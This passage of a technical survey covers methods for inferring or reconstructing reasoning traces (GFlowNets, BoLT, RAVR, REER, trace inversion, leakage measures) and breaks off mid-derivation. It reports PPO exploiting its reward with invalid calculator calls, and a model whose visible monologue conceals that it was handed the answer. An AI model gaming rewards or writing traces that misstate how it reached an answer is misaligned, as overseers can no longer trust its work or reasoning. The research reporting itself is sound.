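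In one test, GPT-J had to add and subtract several integers with a calculator that took only two numbers at a time. It trained on problems with three or four numbers, starting from 50 written traces and 1,000 question-answer pairs. On new four-number problems, the GFlowNet version scored 75.4%, compared with 19.6% for SFT and 13.7% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On five-number problems, longer than any in training, the scores were 40.7%, 12.8% and 5.6%. PPO had found sequences that earned high rewards but weren't valid calculator calls. The reward comes from a language model's own probabilities, so a method that only maximises it can exploit that model's errors.

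The other reasoning task was to label sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. The GFlowNet beat SFT by 7 points with 10 labelled examples, but was 2 points behind with 50. Hu and colleagues tested no model larger than 6 billion parameters.

### Hidden thoughts in ordinary text

The same mathematics applies when there is only a document, with no question or answer. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* uses expectation-maximization, alternating between inferring the hidden thought behind each passage and training on it. The method, BoLT, uses one model in two modes. The model learns to generate a thought and then its passage when the thought comes first in the training text, and to infer the thought from the passage when the thought comes second.

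For each passage, the model in its inferring mode q writes four candidate thoughts, and each candidate gets the weight

w = p(thought, passage) / q(thought | passage)

The program then picks one of the four candidate thoughts at random, in proportion to these weights. A thought gets a higher weight if it is simple and makes the passage more predictable, and a lower weight if it is too obvious once the passage is known. This corrects for off-policy text, a step STaR omits. The weights only affect which of the four thoughts is picked for a given passage, so a passage still contributes a full training example even if all its thoughts have tiny weights.

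The experiments trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web pages. In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote the thoughts for 480 million tokens of text. Accuracy on MATH reached 25.4%, compared with 5.7% for repeated training on the raw text and 11.2% for training on new text throughout. Some of that gain must come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. A fairer baseline is training on the same pages after GPT-4o-mini rewrote them to include reasoning steps, which gave 19.4%.

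In the second experiment, TinyLlama was first trained on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini, then wrote its own, and no step required checking an answer. Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds, and drawing more candidate thoughts per passage, up to eight, gave better models. Performance on GSM8K declined over the rounds when the model was given examples in the prompt, but not when it was fine-tuned on GSM8K.

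### RAVR: the answer-conditioned model as a proposal

Another approach is to sample from a convenient distribution q, called a proposal, and optimise a quantity that can't exceed log p(y | x). Multiplying and dividing each term of the original sum by q(z) turns it into an average over q. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | x, z) ] − KL( q ‖ p(z | x) )

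KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over samples from q, which is zero when the two distributions agree. The first term favours traces that make the answer likely, and the second penalises traces that the model would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the two sides is the divergence from q to the posterior, so the posterior is the best possible proposal.

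In the three-trace example, the left side is log 0.21, or −1.56, and the bound equals it when the proposal is the posterior. A proposal that puts all its probability on the sound trace gives a bound of −2.41, the same as one that puts it all on the lucky trace, so a higher bound is not evidence of sounder reasoning.

RAVR, short for reference-answer-guided variational reasoning, uses the model itself as the proposal, with the correct answer in its prompt. The prompt tells it to write a first-person monologue, as if solving the problem for the first time, without hinting that it knows the answer. The model may think privately before it writes, and only the monologue serves as the trace. Its reward is the improvement over traces written from the question alone:

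R(z) = max( 0, log p(y | x, z) − average of log p(y | x, z′) over unaided traces z′ )

In the example, this gives 2.06 to the sound trace, 0.97 to the lucky one and 0 to the wrong one. Lin and colleagues adjust the log-probability for the length of the answer and measure it after the words "The answer is". The full objective is

average of R(z) − R(z) · KL( p(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x) )

Here p(z | x, y) is the prompted model. GRPO optimises the first term. The second brings the two distributions closer, and because of the factor R(z), only monologues better than the model's unaided average affect the unaided model. Training also includes the plain objective of making the answer likely after an unaided trace.

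Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on either CrossThink-QA, which covers many subjects, or DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that filters out questions on which every attempt gets the same result.

| Training data | Method | Two general tests | Four mathematics tests | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-1.7B | 37.47% | 37.08% | 37.21% |
| CrossThink-QA | GRPO | 45.08% | 42.65% | 43.46% |
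| CrossThink-QA | DAPO | 45.05% | 41.13% | 42.44% |
| CrossThink-QA | RAVR | 48.39% | 42.92% | 44.75% |
| DeepMath | GRPO | 43.88% | 43.04% | 43.32% |
| DeepMath | DAPO | 45.05% | 43.87% | 44.26% |
| DeepMath | RAVR | 45.05% | 45.00% | 45.02% |

RAVR had the best overall average in both halves, by 1.3 and 0.8 points. Its largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, where it scored 40.9% against GRPO's 35.0%. With eight samples per question, RAVR matched or exceeded GRPO with 24 samples.

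Without the reward for improved traces, RAVR did worse than GRPO. Removing the divergence term, which is meant to transfer the benefit of the hint to unaided reasoning, slightly improved results on the mathematics data. Lin and colleagues suggest that in mathematics, having the answer does little more than help the model spot errors and cut short needless checking.

The experiment that motivated RAVR used 50 CrossThink-QA questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts. When given the answer, the model wrote a sound explanation for more than half of them, according to GPT-5, which judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether it showed signs of relying on the answer. The sample was small, and GPT-5 was the only judge. The model may also have been able to solve some of the questions without the answer, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail eight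 times in a row 43% of the time.

Lin and colleagues print only one case in full, a question about which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the ratio of actual output to the maximum possible. Without the answer, the model put hydroelectric power at 80–90% and geothermal at 50–60%, and chose hydroelectric. With the answer (geothermal) in its prompt, it put hydroelectric at 40–60% and geothermal at 60–70% or higher. Its private thinking included the line "The reference answer is D: geothermal. But I need to figure out why." GPT-5 approved the monologue that followed, which didn't mention the hint.

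Lin and colleagues point out that the second set of figures is more accurate. The answer may have prompted better recall, or the model may have adjusted its figures to fit the answer. We can't tell which from this case, because nobody put a wrong answer in the prompt to see whether the figures would change to match it just as readily.

### A prompted model is not a posterior sampler

The derivation requires traces sampled from p(z | x, y), which Bayes' rule defines from the model's behaviour when the answer is not in its prompt. With the answer in its prompt, the model samples from a different distribution, which it has learned for explaining known answers. Its training does not ensure that the two distributions match. Lin and colleagues' proof that the answer improves the average trace is correct for the Bayesian posterior, but RAVR samples from the prompted model.

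Other methods make the same substitution. *In-Token Rationality Optimization* (2025) calls the answer-conditioned posterior an idealised teacher and estimates it by adding the answer to the question. *Efficient Paths and Dense Rewards* (2026) argues that this takes less compute than training a separate model, but acknowledges that the answer may leak into the trace. To address this, it instructs the model to write reasoning that "appears natural and self-derived", though this may change only the style.

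Bayes' rule limits how much conditioning on the answer can raise a trace's probability, which could expose the difference. Because no likelihood exceeds 1, a trace's posterior probability is at most 1/p(y | x) times its prior probability, or 4.8 times in the three-trace example. If a hint makes a trace 1,000 times as likely, conditioning can explain the whole increase only if the model solves the question at most once in 1,000 attempts. On an easier question, the prompt must account for some of the increase.

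Training a model to approximate the posterior can fail too. Before settling on the Markov chain, the TRICE project tried training a guide that was given the answer. At first its traces shrank until they were empty, because the importance weights favoured short ones. After more careful tuning, the guide wrote what the unaided model would have written, including its mistakes, and added the correct answer at the end. The divergence between the guide and the unaided model averaged 0.61 nats (units of the natural logarithm) up to the final answer and was 42.5 nats in the final answer.

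Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem and changed how they trained the proposal. Optimising the lower bound trains the proposal on its own samples, which can include shortcuts such as copying the answer into the trace. They instead put a hint containing the answer in the proposal's prompt and trained it on traces written without the hint. The proposal could then learn to use the answer without being trained on examples that leaked it. With Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, average accuracy on mathematics was 55.7%, compared with 51.4% for SFT on the original traces, which stronger models had written. Removing the hint from the proposal lowered the average to 48.2%.

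*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) notes that improving the answer-conditioned proposal doesn't guarantee a better question-only student, even when a divergence term links the two distributions.

### Showing the start of a solution instead of the answer

If a dataset includes a full worked solution, a developer can show the model the opening and let it continue. The model doesn't see the answer, so it has to reach it by forward reasoning, and the developer keeps only the continuations that end in the correct answer. These are exact samples of what the model would write when it succeeds from that opening. Any departure from the posterior comes from the opening, or from using the reference solution when every continuation fails.

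The length of the opening involves a trade-off, which Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, express as a formula. Suppose the model gets one continuation after the first t tokens of the reference, and training uses the reference itself if that fails, much as TRICE falls back on a stored trace. The divergence from the resulting training examples to the model's own correct traces is

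D_ref − d · S + (1 − d) · log(1 − d)

Here D_ref is the divergence when training uses only the reference, d is the probability that the continuation is correct and differs from the reference, and S is the surprisal of the hidden remainder (the negative log-probability that the model assigns to it). The last term lies between −0.37 and 0, so the best opening is roughly the one that maximises d · S. A long opening makes success likely but leaves little for the model to write. On a hard question with no opening, d is close to zero.

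Their method, Adaptive Reference Guidance, learns which of a few levels of help to use. Each successful continuation is scored by the fraction of the reference's surprisal that the model had to replace. In the last part of one run with Qwen3-8B, continuations succeeded 44% of the time when the model had to replace about a quarter of the surprisal and 24% when it had to replace about half. The level with less help still had the higher average score, 0.099 against 0.080, so training moved in that direction.

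Wang and colleagues applied this to questions on which all eight GRPO attempts had failed. They trained on the whole solution and included the borrowed opening in the loss. Given 12 attempts at each of 150 competition problems, Qwen3-8B solved 70.0%, compared with 62.7% for GRPO and 67.3% for the two best rival methods. Qwen3-4B solved 67.3%, one problem more than with the best rival method.

Inserting only the reference solution into those failed groups gave 56.7% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 64.0% for GRPO without any reference. Adding correct text that the model would rarely write can evidently be worse than adding no example. No one has directly compared RAVR with Adaptive Reference Guidance, but RAVR needs only an answer, which may be a single word, while the latter needs a written-out solution.

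## Reconstructing the thinking behind finished texts, code and model outputs

Most of the methods above need a short answer that a program can check or a model can score, which short stories and software repositories don't have. Several research groups instead show a model the finished work and ask for the planning that could have led to it. They can't check that planning for correctness, so many of them measure how much it helps a model predict the finished work.

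### Searching for a plan that fits a finished text

REER, short for reverse-engineered reasoning, applies this idea to writing. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, start from a request x and a good finished text y. They search for the trace z under which y has the lowest perplexity:

PPL(y | x, z) = exp( − (1/L) · Σ log p(y_t | x, z, y_1 … y_(t−1)) )

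L is the number of tokens in y, so perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The search has four steps:

1. Show a model the request and the finished text, and have it write a first-person plan for producing that text.
2. Take one segment of the plan and have the model write more detailed alternatives, with the request, the text and the rest of the plan in view.
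3. Put each alternative into the plan and compute the perplexity of the finished text. Keep the version with the lowest perplexity, which may be the original.
4. Repeat with the next segment, until the perplexity reaches a target or the search reaches its limit of iterations.

Perplexity cannot rise from one step to the next. Because y already exists, scoring a candidate takes a single pass through the model, with no need to generate a new story or judge its quality.

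One filter then discards plans that still contain deliberation in their last tenth, because a student model might learn from them never to stop thinking. A second filter discards plans that keep repeating the same phrases.

The result is DeepWriting-20K, a public set of 20,000 traces for about 16,000 requests in 25 categories. The finished texts came from a Reddit forum for writing prompts, classic books on Project Gutenberg, and public datasets of requests and responses. The classic books had no accompanying requests, so GPT-4o made up a suitable one from each opening.

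### What DeepWriter's scores depend on

Wang, Que and colleagues made DeepWriter-8B by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model without chat training, on about 37,000 examples drawn from these traces and from public ones for mathematics, code and science. The table compares it with other models and with versions of it that each leave out one training ingredient. The last column is the average over WritingBench's six domains.

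| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative text | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| Without the perplexity search | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| Without words such as "Hmm" and "Wait" | 87.0 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Without any of the 20,000 examples | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
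| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 | 89.3 | 82.9 | 88.3 | 60.4 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |

Language models did the scoring. GPT-4o judged HelloBench and Claude 3.7 judged the other two, although both also appear in the comparison.

Removing the 20,000 examples lowered the WritingBench score by 9.2 points, but this removed the finished texts as well as their traces, leaving only mathematics, code and science to train on. The ablations don't include a run on the same texts without traces, which would show what the traces add. Skipping the search is a cleaner comparison because both versions have the same texts and some kind of plan. It lowered the score by 3.8 points on WritingBench and 8.1 on LongBench-Write, which tests very long outputs. Refined plans also tend to be longer, so length may explain part of that difference. Reducing the number of long traces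 lowered the WritingBench score by 2.3 points, and reducing the number of short ones lowered it by 1.7.

LongWriter-8B is a weak baseline because it builds on an older base model. *R²-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes stronger baselines. On WritingBench, a model it lists as Reverse-Engineering-8B, apparently DeepWriter, scored 73.1. The standard Qwen3-8B, with its maker's own fine-tuning, scored 71.8, and a Qwen3-8B trained by distillation (imitating another model's outputs) scored 78.8. REER therefore brought a base model to roughly the level of the standard Qwen3-8B, but well below the distilled model.

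Reasoning traces may add little to writing tasks. Liu and colleagues found that letting Qwen3-8B reason before it answered raised its WritingBench score from 71.2 to 71.8, while its score on 500 MATH problems rose from 86.8 to 96.4. The writing traces consisted mostly of setting subgoals and rarely included checking a draft or abandoning an approach.

### Good planning or leaked content

A trace can make a text predictable by explaining its structure or by revealing its contents, and perplexity doesn't distinguish between the two. In the hidden-variable view, REER maximises the likelihood p(y | x, z) and ignores the prior p(z | x), so an unrestricted search would favour a trace that copies y. Suppose the earlier example had a fourth trace that states the answer, with a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 1. Its share of the posterior would be under 0.5%, but a search for the lowest perplexity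 would rank it first. BoLT's importance weights and RAVR's divergence penalty both count against such a trace.

Wang, Que and colleagues relied on their prompts to prevent copying. In the first prompt, they included the promise "I will NOT copy the solution" and asked for an outline resembling a prototype of the text. In the second, they asked for a draft that is neither too vague nor a direct copy. However, they also asked for specific content, and the search then favours whichever draft makes the text most predictable. Neither filter checks for copied passages, and the evaluation doesn't measure how much of each text reappears in its plan.

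In fiction, planning and leaking are hard to tell apart. A writer who decides on the hero's name and the ending is planning, and a student model that learns to draft before writing may produce better stories. But a plan can either give a reason for the ending or merely announce it, and if both make the text equally predictable, the search won't favor the plan that gives a reason.

*REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) is a follow-up that addresses the problem. It adapts the method to ordinary documents, adding an explanatory note before sentences that are hard to predict. A model discards first drafts that contain target leakage, defined as repeating or closely paraphrasing the words or facts that come next. The method also skips sentences that the context can't support, such as those that introduce an arbitrary name or date. Only 0.05% of the 13-word sequences in the finished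 notes also appear in the source document.

That figure rules out extensive copying, but a paraphrase would pass the test. The leakage check also comes before the perplexity search, so the rewriting during the search could introduce leaks. On the sentences and passages the notes were meant to explain, perplexity fell from 24.8 to 21.9 with the first drafts and to 20.5 after the search. Most of the improvement therefore came from the first drafts, which had already passed the check.

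Another way to prevent copying is to have the student write the trace from the request alone, without seeing the text. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning. A step earns credit if it contains a phrase such as "wait" and makes the reference text more likely. The reward depends on the number of such steps, not on how much more likely each makes the text, and it levels off as they accumulate, to discourage padding. A second reward ranks each complete attempt against others at the same request. Jiang and colleagues report that a Qwen3-8B trained this way beat DeepWriter-8B by more than 10 points on a creative-writing test. The two models also had different training data, so the difference doesn't measure how much leakage hurts performance.

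### Development histories for finished code

Leakage matters less when the history is supposed to contain the finished work. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an imaginary development history for each of about 300,000 repositories from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

In these histories, a main agent describes what the project should do and plans the order in which to create its files. For each file, it calls a sub-agent, which plans the contents, reads any other files it needs, and writes the code. In one example, the project is a small calculator. The main agent decides to create the arithmetic file first because the main program depends on it, and a sub-agent later reads that file before writing the main program. Qwen3-30B-A3B writes the whole exchange, including the tools' responses, so no agents actually run.

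To keep the history close to the repository, a program extracts the file tree, a graph of which files import which, and the classes and functions in each file. The model has these as input while it writes. The program then replaces the simulated result of each file read with the file's real contents, and the code in each writing step with the real code, so only the plans and reasoning remain invented.

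This grounding makes the reconstructed history less realistic. Zeng and colleagues want to recover planning, debugging and repeated refinement, but every writing step contains the final code, so the history can't show a programmer saving a faulty version and repairing it later. Any debugging has to appear in the reasoning text.

They then refined the reasoning with REER's search, trying two alternatives for each step over three rounds. The sub-agents' reasoning grew from about 900 to 2,300 tokens per history. Repositories averaged 4,866 tokens of code, and their finished histories averaged 12,083 tokens.

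To test the histories, they continued pretraining Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20 billion tokens. Only 12% of those tokens differed between the runs in the table.

| Benchmark | Raw code | Histories | Histories after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | 34.76 | 36.59 | 37.20 |
| LongCodeBench, 32,000 tokens | 34.16 | 34.51 | 36.46 |
| LongCodeBench, 64,000 tokens | 27.37 | 31.05 | 30.26 |
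| MATH | 2.18 | 3.72 | 3.76 |
| GSM8K | 61.94 | 61.94 | 60.96 |
| APTBench, skills for agents | 29.02 | 30.10 | 29.65 |

The gains over raw code are modest. On HumanEval, the better version solved four more of the 164 problems. Still, the runs used equal numbers of tokens, so those with histories covered fewer than half as many repositories.

The search consistently made the code more predictable, but it raised three of these six scores and lowered the other three. On an APTBench task that tests open-ended planning for research questions, the score fell from 16.11 with raw code to 13.42 with histories and 10.40 after the search. Although the search helped DeepWriter, lower perplexity is evidently not a reliable sign of better training material.

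### Thinking text in pretraining documents

Most pretraining documents have neither a request nor a repository structure. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked a reasoning model to simulate an expert analysing each document, then appended the analysis to the document. The training loss covers both the document and the analysis. Because the analysis comes after the document, it can't help the student model predict that document. It is closer to a reader's commentary than a reconstruction of how the author wrote the text.

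Two 8-billion-parameter models were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The one trained on plain documents scored 19.2% on GSM8K and 9.1% on MATH. The one trained on documents with added thinking scored 50.1% and 21.8%, even though its training data contained only about a third as many documents. After the same fine-tuning on reasoning traces, the gap on MATH widened, with the models scoring 33.8% and 82.4% on a 500-problem subset.

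Some of this gain must come from Qwen3-8B, the much stronger model that wrote the thinking. The experiment has no control for this like the rewritten pages in the BoLT experiments. But one result suggests that the helper's strength isn't the only factor. In a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter student, thinking written by a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 41.0% over eight benchmarks, compared with 38.5% for thinking written by a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model's explanations may suit a small student better.

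Other methods put the thinking inside the document. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a teacher that inserts thoughts between segments and leaves the original text intact. Que and colleagues insert notes, at most about one per thousand tokens. Each note comes before the sentence it explains, so that it can help the model predict what follows. The notes expanded 23 billion tokens of source text to 42 billion. They trained two 680-million-parameter models on mixtures that also included 500 billion tokens of general text.

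The notes raised the score on BIG-Bench Hard from 53.0% to 55.1% and on MATH from 34.2% to 35.7%. All three programming scores fell by 1.8 to 2.7 points. Que and colleagues found that prose notes can break up the structure of a program and lead the model to mix explanations into its code.

### Training a model to write the missing trace

All these methods prompt a general-purpose model for reasoning. A developer can instead train a model to write it, using examples whose real traces are available. Wang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write the thinking from a question and its final response, then applied it to documents. Their student models' average over the eight benchmarks rose only from 38.5% to 39.0%, but the documents were quite different from the questions and responses the fine-tuned model had been trained on.

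The approach worked better on the answers of other reasoning models. Companies often show users the answer and a short summary but hide the full trace, partly to stop competitors from training on it. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) tested how much protection hiding the trace gives. Its method, Trace Inversion, trains a model to produce a full trace from a question, its answer and, optionally, a summary.

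Training a model on forward traces and the answers they led to also teaches it to approximate the posterior p(trace | question, answer) for the model that wrote the traces, which prompting alone doesn't ensure. Expectation-maximization over hidden thoughts has the same target. The approximation is less certain when the questions or answers come from a different model.

DeepSeek-R1's traces are public, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the reconstructions with the originals, which averaged 6,131 tokens. The table shows results for a reconstructing model trained on traces from a much weaker model than R1. Token F1 measures token overlap by combining the fraction of the reconstruction found in the original with the fraction of the original found in the reconstruction.

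| Method | Average length | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, with summary | 979 | 35.4 |
| Prompting, answer only | 1,040 | 37.6 |
| Trace Inversion, with summary | 4,972 | 52.8 |
| Trace Inversion, answer only | 5,434 | 49.0 |

With a summary, the trained model wrote traces about 81% as long as the originals. Prompting produced traces about 16% as long, so they must have left out most of the intermediate work. The F1 of 52.8 is harder to interpret because any two solutions to the same problem will share numbers, symbols and common words, and the measure ignores their order. The evaluation doesn't compare two independent R1 traces for the same question, which would show how much overlap to expect by chance.

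The students also learned more from the reconstructed traces than from the visible outputs. The next table shows the accuracy of two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, after training on different material from R1. JEEBench contains physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

| Training material | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
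|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Answers only | 61.0% | 44.0% | 21.6% | 17.2% |
| Summaries and answers | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| The weaker model's own traces | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
| Reconstructed, answer only | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Reconstructed, with summary | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real traces | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

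With the summary, Qwen scored 8 points higher on JEEBench than the untrained model, compared with only 1.4 points higher without it. On MATH500, Qwen barely improved even with the summary, but it avoided the large drop that came from training on bare answers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, whose traces are hidden. When the reconstructing model had learned from R1, Qwen trained on the reconstructed traces scored 76.0% on MATH500 and 43.7% on JEEBench, compared with 68.4% and 27.6% when trained on answers alone. But training on R1's own traces gave 72.2% and 43.7%, and Llama scored higher on both tests with R1's traces than with reconstructed ones. Reconstruction adds little when good traces are already available. When the weaker model was the only source of traces, Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench with reconstruction and 19.7% without it.

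For companies, this means answers and summaries reveal more than their length suggests. Making the visible reasoning harder to imitate doesn't solve the problem, because the reconstruction doesn't need that reasoning.

### A plausible route to the output

These traces are written after the fact, so they don't record how the output came about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their reconstructions match the hidden traces of a closed model, but argue that this doesn't matter if student models learn from them. Real traces may even be worse for training than reconstructed ones. When the reconstructing model had learned from R1's own traces, Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after training on reconstructed traces and 72.2% after training on real ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the real traces' dead ends and changes of direction, which the reconstructions mostly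 leave out. The difference is only about 11 problems out of 500, so the experiment needs repeating.

REER's prompts instead add hesitation. Under these prompts, the model has to use phrases such as "Wait no" and avoid the past tense, so that it writes as if the finished story it was given didn't exist yet. Without these phrases, DeepWriter's score for literature and arts fell from 70.6 to 62.0. The hesitation seems to help the student, but it isn't evidence that any author hesitated. Some of the source texts came from collections of chatbot conversations, where there may have been no human planning to recover.

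People who reconstruct an author's thinking can't confirm what the author actually thought either. For *COIG-Writer* (2025), a set of 1,665 Chinese texts in 51 genres, human annotators worked out a request that could have inspired each text and the decisions behind it. The checks cover only whether the request, the reasoning and the text are consistent with one another. *COIG-Writer* also found that training on this material became stable only when developers added at least 20,000 general examples.

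In *MINDLOOM*, Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) use a related method. They work backwards through solved problems to find the steps that make each one hard, then reuse those steps to build new problems. Their claim is more limited. They write that their analysis is "not meant to recover the original authoring history" and is useful whether or not it matches that history.

Low perplexity likewise shows only that a trace helps a particular model predict a particular text, and very different traces could do that equally well. Evidence about how the text was really produced would have to come from elsewhere, such as an author's drafts or the saved versions of a program. Among these methods, only Trace Inversion has a real trace for comparison, and even that trace, which R1 wrote before its answer, may not reflect what produced the answer.

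## Measuring and reducing the answer's influence on a trace

A trace can be useful for training even if it doesn't record how the answer was really reached. But if the teacher could see the answer while writing the trace, the student may learn a way of writing that only works when the answer is known. The teacher samples from p(z | x, y), where x is the question, y is the answer and z is the trace, while the student will have to sample from p(z | x). Peng and colleagues call this a train-inference mismatch. They argue that such traces teach a direct, confident style with little exploration, which fails when the student doesn't already know the answer.

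One of their examples shows an obvious case of the problem. A user asked why some teenage girls become fixated on women footballers' private lives, and then asked about "shipping", which means imagining romances between people. A model with the finished response in its prompt wrote that its thinking "aligns perfectly with the structure and content of the assistant's provided response". A student model trained on that sentence learns to mention a response that it won't be given. Most of the answer's influence is harder to spot, so Peng and colleagues devised three measures of it.

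### Three measures of influence

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min( n_z(w), n_y(w) ) / Σ idf(w) · n_y(w)

The sums cover the words in the answer, except for common function words and words already in the question. Word w occurs n_z(w) times in the trace and n_y(w) times in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. A model can lower this score by paraphrasing.

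Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps a model predict the trace. It uses entropy (H), the average surprisal of the next token, which is zero when the model is certain:

A_traj = (1/T) · Σ_t [ H(z_t | x, z_<t) − H(z_t | x, y, z_<t) ]

T is the length of the trace, and z_<t is everything in it before token t. Suppose a model given only the question assigns 50% probability to each of two next tokens, so its entropy is 1 bit. If adding the answer changes the probabilities to 90% and 10%, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and this position contributes 0.53 bits to the sum. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at only five points, between 10% and 90% of the way through each trace.

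Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the trace helps a model predict the answer. With ℓ for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, in bits, it is

A_prob = [ ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x) ] / [ −ℓ(y | x) ]

with negative values set to zero. If the average is −2.0 bits per token from the question alone and −0.5 after the trace, the trace has removed 1.5 of the 2.0 bits, and the score is 0.75.

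A sound derivation also scores high on this measure if it makes the answer almost certain. For a correct solution to an arithmetic problem, the score would be close to 1 whether the writer derived the result or copied it. The measure is more informative in these experiments because each answer is a complete chat response, and good reasoning about a request should narrow down what the response covers without determining its exact wording. The requests came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Qwen3-Max wrote and repeatedly refined a response to each.

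### What a forward trace scores

To find out which scores to expect, Peng and colleagues made four kinds of control trace:

- a forward trace, written from the question alone
- the response itself, put in place of a trace
- a forward trace followed by an unordered list of terms from the response, which gives the response away without having steered the reasoning
- the start of the response with most content words replaced by placeholders, which is easy to predict from the response but reveals little of it

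Forward traces removed 0.26% of the response's surprisal, compared with 5.8% for traces that Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote with the response in view. The entropy gap, multiplied by 100, was 2.3 for forward traces and 31.5 for the others. This suggests that the higher scores come mostly from seeing the response rather than from reasoning about the request. But a forward trace may lead to a different response from the one Qwen3-Max refined, in which case it would score low however good its reasoning was.

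Peng and colleagues converted the scores to a common scale, on which forward traces average 0 and the median of their four main methods is 50 before any averaging over individual traces. A lower score means the answer had less influence on the trace.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
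| Hide the answer, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Plan with a skeleton | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

They also sort individual traces into zones and count a trace as authentic reasoning if it scores below 50 on both the trajectory and probabilistic scales. 38.0% of neutral traces and 54.8% of skeleton-guided ones qualify. The cut-off depends on how the four methods scored, so it is useful only for ranking the methods and can't establish that any particular trace is a genuine derivation.

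### Telling the model to hide the answer

The obvious remedy is to forbid the model to reveal the answer. The suppression prompt tells the model three times not to output or hint at the solution in its explanation. A stronger version includes the threat that any leak will be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler".

These prompts lowered lexical overlap slightly, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5, or from 31.5 to 34.7 before rescaling. Peng and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Wegner's ironic process theory. People who try not to think of a white bear have to keep checking whether they are thinking of one, which keeps the bear in mind. A model that must not reveal an answer may similarly have to keep track of it while choosing each token.

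They present this as a hypothesis and list tests they have not run. If the hypothesis is right, a model under suppression should attend more to the answer's tokens, its activations should carry more information about the answer, and altering those activations should change the trace more.

The increase is also uncertain. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8. On Qwen3-4B-Thinking, two other baselines labelled as suppression variants scored slightly below the neutral prompt. An earlier version of the study used a different measure, based on how entropy varies over a trace, and suppression appeared to raise that score too. After a rerun with a proper forward baseline, suppression scored 10.65 and the neutral prompt 10.88. Peng and colleagues dropped the measure, partly because it depended heavily on trace length.

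Two language models judged how much 500 traces depended on the answer, and they disagreed on whether suppressed traces depended on it less than neutral ones. On a scale where higher means more dependent, Claude Opus 4.6 gave neutral traces 3.56 and suppressed ones 3.59, while GPT-5.4 gave them 4.48 and 4.38.

Other work supports part of the explanation. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to do so, especially after a long or related distracting passage. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt didn't mention.

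But Peng and colleagues' neutral prompt also shows the answer, so the relevant comparison is between a forbidden concept and one the model may mention freely. Ramnauth and Scassellati made this comparison and found that detection under suppression approached the level for open mention in one analysis, but faded in the later layers in another. Average attention to the concept's tokens was slightly lower under suppression, although it increased in a few attention heads (separate components of the attention operation). Forbidden information evidently stays in the model, but it is much less clear whether forbidding it strengthens its influence.

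### Planning with a skeleton

Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR) gives the model writing the trace a plan instead of a prohibition. Given the question and the response, the model first writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference, evaluation or backtracking, and a short description of the operation. The description should leave out the result, as in "calculate the ratio" rather than "calculate 0.5". The model then writes a paragraph of reasoning for each step, given the skeleton, the question and the response.

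Peng and colleagues derive a limit on how much a skeleton S of n steps can reveal about the response:

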